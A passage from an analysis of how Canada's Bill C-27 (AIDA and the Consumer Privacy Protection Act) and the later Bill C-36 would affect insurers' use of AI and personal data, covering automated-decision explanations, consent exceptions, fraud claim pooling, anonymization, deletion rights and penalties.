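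AIDA would have reduced such differences by giving both applicants the same basic protections against harm and bias. It wouldn't have eliminated them, because some local insurers might have fallen outside the federal trade power and AIDA did not require explanations of individual decisions. A national minimum that treated compliance with equivalent sector rules as compliance with AIDA would have been better than either a blanket exemption or three separate sets of paperwork.

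Insurers had a commercial reason to prefer their existing supervisors even where the duties were the same. OSFI and the AMF know how insurance pricing works, and both scale their expectations to a company's size and risk. The new Commissioner would have had to learn the business. With reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the Commissioner could have entered an insurer's offices, copied its data and tested its models, or ordered an independent audit at the insurer's expense. The Commissioner could also have demanded confidential details of underwriting models, which are valuable to competitors. The amendments included confidentiality rules, but an insurer would still have been disclosing its pricing methods to one more regulator.

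## Consumer privacy rules and insurers' use of personal data

Unlike AIDA, Part 1 of Bill C-27, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have entitled a refused applicant to an explanation. The CPPA would also have affected far more of an insurer's work, because it covered the personal information in every application and claim, whether or not the insurer used AI.

Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own privacy laws for companies, and the bill would have let the federal cabinet exempt organizations from the CPPA for information they handled within one of those provinces. Information that crossed a provincial border would have stayed under the federal act, according to a marked-up copy of the bill from Fasken. An insurer that underwrote Calgary applications in Toronto would therefore have had to consider both Alberta's law and the CPPA for the same customer.

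### Explaining a decision

The CPPA defined an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces human judgment. The definition included rules-based systems and regression analysis as well as machine learning, so software that looks up premiums in a table could have counted, though it probably wasn't AI under AIDA.

If such a system made a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a "significant impact" on someone, that person could have asked for an explanation. According to the law firm Blakes, the company would have had to provide the type of personal information it used, the source of that information, and the reasons or main factors behind the result. The 45-year-old smoker might have learned that the insurer relied on a blood test and a health questionnaire, and that high blood pressure counted most against the application. If the blood pressure reading came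 from someone else's file, the smoker could have asked for a correction.

It is less clear whether the dental claims tool would have a significant impact. A week's delay in paying for two crowns may not qualify, but the same delay in a disability benefit that a nurse relies on for rent probably would. Blakes thought it unclear whether "significant impact" would match AIDA's "high-impact", so an insurer might have had to meet all of AIDA's duties for a tool without owing the patient an explanation of its output.

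The right also would have applied only if the person asked. Companies would have had to publish a general account of their automated systems, but few people read those, and someone who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to ask about it. Since September 2023, Quebec has had a stronger rule, which requires a company to tell people when it bases a decision about them exclusively on automated processing. An insurer could do this with one sentence in a refusal letter. But the rule does little for the many applicants whose files an underwriter also reads, because those decisions aren't exclusively automated.

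A witness told the committee on 30 November 2023 that people can't challenge an algorithm's decision if they don't understand it, and that those affected by high-impact systems should also be able to turn to a human who can revise the result (House of Commons, 2023). The bill did not include a right to such human review. Insurers could probably have complied with one more easily than most companies, since they already employ underwriters and claims examiners.

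### Consent for an application or a claim

The CPPA would have kept consent as the default. Before ordering the smoker's blood test, the insurer would have had to explain in plain language what it was collecting, how and why, the foreseeable consequences, and what kinds of third parties might receive the results. It would have needed express consent unless implied consent was appropriate given the sensitivity of the information and the person's reasonable expectations. Implied consent is hard to justify for medical records.

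The act then made some large exceptions. An organization could collect and use personal information without consent for listed "business activities", including whatever was necessary to provide a product the person had requested. Underwriting fits this well, since an insurer can't price a life policy without knowing something about the applicant's health. The exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use and the organization wasn't trying to influence the person's behaviour or decisions. An insurer that collected step counts from a fitness tracker to encourage policyholders to exercise would have failed the second condition.

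The exception would have changed less than it seems because it didn't cover disclosure. The smoker's doctor would still have needed a legal basis to send records to the insurer, and the insurer would have needed one to pass the file to most outside companies, so in practice insurers would have kept their consent forms.

A second exception covered activities in which the company had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any adverse effect on the person. An insurer might have relied on it to use old applications to check whether its underwriters had predicted deaths accurately. It would first have had to assess the possible harm and record its reasoning. One witness, quoted by openparliament.ca, supported the exceptions because people don't read long privacy policies. The witness treated the documentation duty as a safeguard. Relying on documentation instead of consent is reasonable for routine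 analysis, but less so for a new use of medical records that the patient would have refused if asked.

People could also have withdrawn their consent, subject to the law and the reasonable terms of a contract. The nurse with the back injury could have told the insurer to stop collecting medical reports, but the disability plan would almost certainly make payment depend on those reports. The insurer would have had to explain that withdrawing consent could stop the payments.

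Even when an exception meant it didn't need consent, an organization could handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. This test took into account how sensitive the information was, how well the method worked and whether a less intrusive method would do at a similar cost. Software that analyzes a claimant's voice for signs of lying would have had trouble meeting the test, particularly if the insurer couldn't prove that it worked.

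Critics disagreed partly with how much weight the bill gave business needs in judgments like this. The act's purpose clause set individuals' right of privacy alongside organizations' need to use personal information. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) objected to the way the bill framed privacy rights. The speaking notes in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023) were more favourable, describing the bill as an improvement on both PIPEDA and an earlier attempt at reform, Bill C-11, but they listed privacy as a fundamental right first among the themes of the office's review.

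The life insurers had defended the consent model some years earlier. CLHIA's *Submission to the OPC's Consultation on Consent under PIPEDA* (2016) discussed the "transparency paradox", in which a notice complete enough to be accurate is often too long for anyone to read. It reported that the association's members had revised their notices over many years and believed they had found the right balance. The association later told MPs reviewing PIPEDA that the existing model was generally effective and workable, according to a House of Commons transcript. These statements suggest that the industry was not trying to escape consent, though neither is evidence of what it thought of the CPPA's exceptions.

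### Fraud and the pooled claims

The association had asked for an exception to the consent requirement in fraud cases. On 26 March 2015 (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2015), its general counsel, Frank Zinatelli, told MPs studying Bill S-4's changes to PIPEDA that insurers normally obtained consent but sometimes couldn't, for example when the suspect was a service provider to a member of a workplace plan and had no contract with the insurer. Asking a suspect's permission could also defeat the purpose of an investigation.

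Since Bill S-4 passed, PIPEDA has allowed companies, within limits, to share personal information without consent to investigate a breach of an agreement or to detect, suppress or prevent fraud. The CPPA would have kept these exceptions. If two insurers suspected the same dentist of billing for crowns that patients never received, they could have compared files without warning the dentist.

Insurers operate nationally, and Zinatelli also argued that federal and provincial privacy rules should match to avoid "unproductive duplication and confusion" (openparliament.ca). Part of the case for S-4's fraud provisions was that Alberta and British Columbia already had similar ones. Zinatelli also pointed to the industry's history, including privacy guidelines from 1980 that the association described as the first from any Canadian industry group.

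The association returned to provincial privacy law in 2021. It made submissions to British Columbia's review of its privacy act on 5 August and to Ontario, which was considering a private-sector privacy law, on 7 September. Bill C-11 died between the two, on 15 August, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Both submissions came before C-27 was made public, so they can't be read as comments on it.

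By the time Bill C-27 arrived, insurers had more at stake than the occasional exchange of files, because they had started a project with Shift Technology to pool claims data. CLHIA's *Life and health insurers to use advanced artificial intelligence* (2022) cited as precedent the property and casualty insurers and banks that had pooled data for several years and caught fraud that way. If a physiotherapist bills each of three insurers for eight hours of treatment on the same day, the claims look ordinary to each insurer, but the combined claims show an impossible 24 hours of treatment. CLHIA reported on the Shift Technology project again in 2025.

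How the CPPA would have treated the pool depended mostly on its definition of "anonymize". The act didn't apply to anonymized information, which a company had to alter irreversibly so that nobody could identify an individual from it, directly or indirectly, "by any means". Information that no longer identified someone directly but still carried some risk of identification was "de-identified", and for most purposes it remained personal information.

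Health claims are hard to anonymize to that standard. If an insurer removes the name from a claim for a rare-disease drug in a town of 4,000 people, a neighbour may still recognize the patient. The insurer can also remove the town, the date and the exact drug, but those details help the software find suspicious patterns. The project also needs some way for investigators to identify the provider, because otherwise it couldn't catch anyone.

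If the pooled records had counted only as de-identified, the insurers would have needed another legal basis for sharing them:

- The act let companies use de-identified information without consent for internal research and analysis, but a pool shared by competing insurers isn't internal to any of them.
- The legitimate interest exception covered collection and use, not disclosure.
- A company could send information to a service provider such as Shift without consent, but this fits one insurer hiring a contractor better than many insurers combining their records.
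- The fraud exception allowed disclosure between companies, but only where it was reasonable and where seeking consent would compromise the work. That is easy to argue for one suspicious dentist and much harder for millions of honest patients.

The last of these was probably the insurers' best fallback. They could have argued that no one can find dishonest claims without comparing them with honest ones, which is true, and that patients lose very little privacy if nobody looks at their names. A regulator might have accepted that, but few companies would want to build a national programme without knowing that it would.

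Insurers therefore had good reason to want a more practical definition of anonymized data. No record has been found of the CLHIA asking for one, but others did. The Canadian Anonymization Network set up a working group on C-27 in August 2022 and held a workshop with more than 100 participants. Its witness told the committee that its most important recommendation concerned this definition (testimony on openparliament.ca). If any conceivable method of identification disqualifies a dataset, companies have little incentive to go beyond removing names. But a looser test also puts more data outside the law altogether, so patients would depend on insurers to judge the risk of identification correctly.

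### Deletion requests

The CPPA would have given people a right to have a company dispose of their information, which the Library of Parliament described as a right to erasure. Suppose the smoker asks the insurer to delete the file after the refusal. The insurer no longer needs the blood test to provide a policy, which seems to support the request. But it could have refused to delete the file if it needed the information for a legal proceeding, if the law or a reasonable contract term required it to keep the file, or if it couldn't separate the smoker's information from another person's.

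The nurse would have had a much weaker case while the disability claim was open, because the insurer would still have been using the medical reports to decide each month's payment.

Bill C-27 would have let a company "dispose" of personal information by either deleting or anonymizing it. Anonymizing was the more useful option for life insurers, who need decades of records to learn how long people with a given condition tend to live. It would have let them keep that knowledge after a customer left. But the bill defined anonymizing strictly, so an insurer that removed a smoker's name but kept the birth date, postal code and diagnosis probably wouldn't have disposed of the information.

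### Penalties and lawsuits

Under PIPEDA, the Privacy Commissioner can investigate and make recommendations but cannot fine a company. Under the CPPA, the Commissioner could have ordered an insurer to change its practices and recommended a penalty, and a new tribunal would have decided whether to impose it. The CPPA capped these penalties at the greater of $10 million and 3 per cent of gross global revenue, and fines for the most serious offences at the greater of $25 million and 5 per cent of that revenue. AIDA had the same limits.

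Option consommateurs (2023), a Quebec consumer group, still told the committee that the law was too weak. The group has brought large privacy class actions, including one against Google, so it had practical experience of getting companies to pay compensation.

The CPPA's private right of action was narrower than the ordinary right to sue. If an insurer sent the nurse's psychiatric notes to the hospital by mistake, the nurse could have sued under the act only after a finding that the insurer had broken the law, or a conviction. The nurse would then have had two years to sue for the loss. A single claim might be small, but a faulty system that exposed the records of 20,000 plan members would have been a much bigger worry for the insurer.

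The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked Parliament to streamline the review of the Commissioner's decisions and to change the bill's timelines. Each extra stage of review gave a company another chance to get a bad decision corrected, but it also made the nurse wait longer. The office also wanted more freedom to work with other Canadian bodies on privacy matters. Insurers might have welcomed this, since they had complained about reporting the same incident to several regulators.

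### Bill C-36

The government tried again on 15 June 2026, when Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act in place of most of PIPEDA. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) found that it keeps most of the CPPA, including the consent rules, the business activities exception, disposal requests, the maximum penalties and the private right of action. These are the main changes for insurers:

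| Matter | CPPA (Bill C-27) | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| AI statute | AIDA, in the same bill | None |
| Personal information | Information about an identifiable individual | Also covers information that a company infers about the individual |
| Legitimate interest | Collection and use, after an assessment | Also disclosure, after a privacy impact assessment |
| Anonymized data | No one could identify an individual by any means | No reasonably foreseeable risk of identification in the circumstances |
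| Automated decisions | Explanation if the impact could be significant | Explanation if there is a "legal or similarly significant effect", and a chance to put one's case to an employee who can review the decision |
| Information leaving Canada | No compulsory privacy impact assessment | Compulsory assessment, with measures against the risks |
| Regulator | Privacy Commissioner and a tribunal | A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission |

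The fraud pool would have a stronger legal basis. Insurers would have a more realistic standard for anonymizing claims, and if the data didn't meet it, they could try to justify the sharing as a legitimate interest. They would first have to assess the effects on patients, and the bill expressly classes health information as sensitive. The softer standard predates 2026, as the industry committee had adopted similar amendments before C-27 died.

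Applicants would also benefit. An insurer's risk score for the smoker would probably count as inferred information, so the smoker could ask to see it, subject to the act's exceptions. The chance to reach a human reviewer provides much of what the November 2023 witness found missing.

Pricing is the least settled part of the privacy rules. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* reported that the bill would restrict businesses that use personal data to charge individual consumers higher prices, but that details were still missing. The obvious target is a shop that estimates how much each customer is willing to pay. Life insurers also openly use personal data to charge some individuals more, so they would want the final rules to distinguish a customer's risk from their willingness to pay.

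The new regulator has drawn the most organized opposition. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, objects in its *Fix Bill C-36* campaign that the bill moves oversight of private-sector privacy from an independent commissioner to a cabinet-appointed body reporting to the AI minister, who is also trying to attract foreign investment. Insurers would also have a practical concern, since the regulator doesn't exist yet and another bill, C-34, has to pass first to create it.

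Bill C-36 had reached second reading by the summer, but its official page, Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), listed no debate at that stage in late July. In September, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill's outcome would depend on the fall session. Even if it passes, companies may have years to prepare, as Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) put the expected start at about 2030.

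The CLHIA's view of C-36 is not yet clear. Its *Submission on Bill S-5* makes recommendations to a Senate committee on another bill with privacy implications, the Connected Care for Canadians Act, but that bill concerns health care information rather than the general privacy rules for companies.
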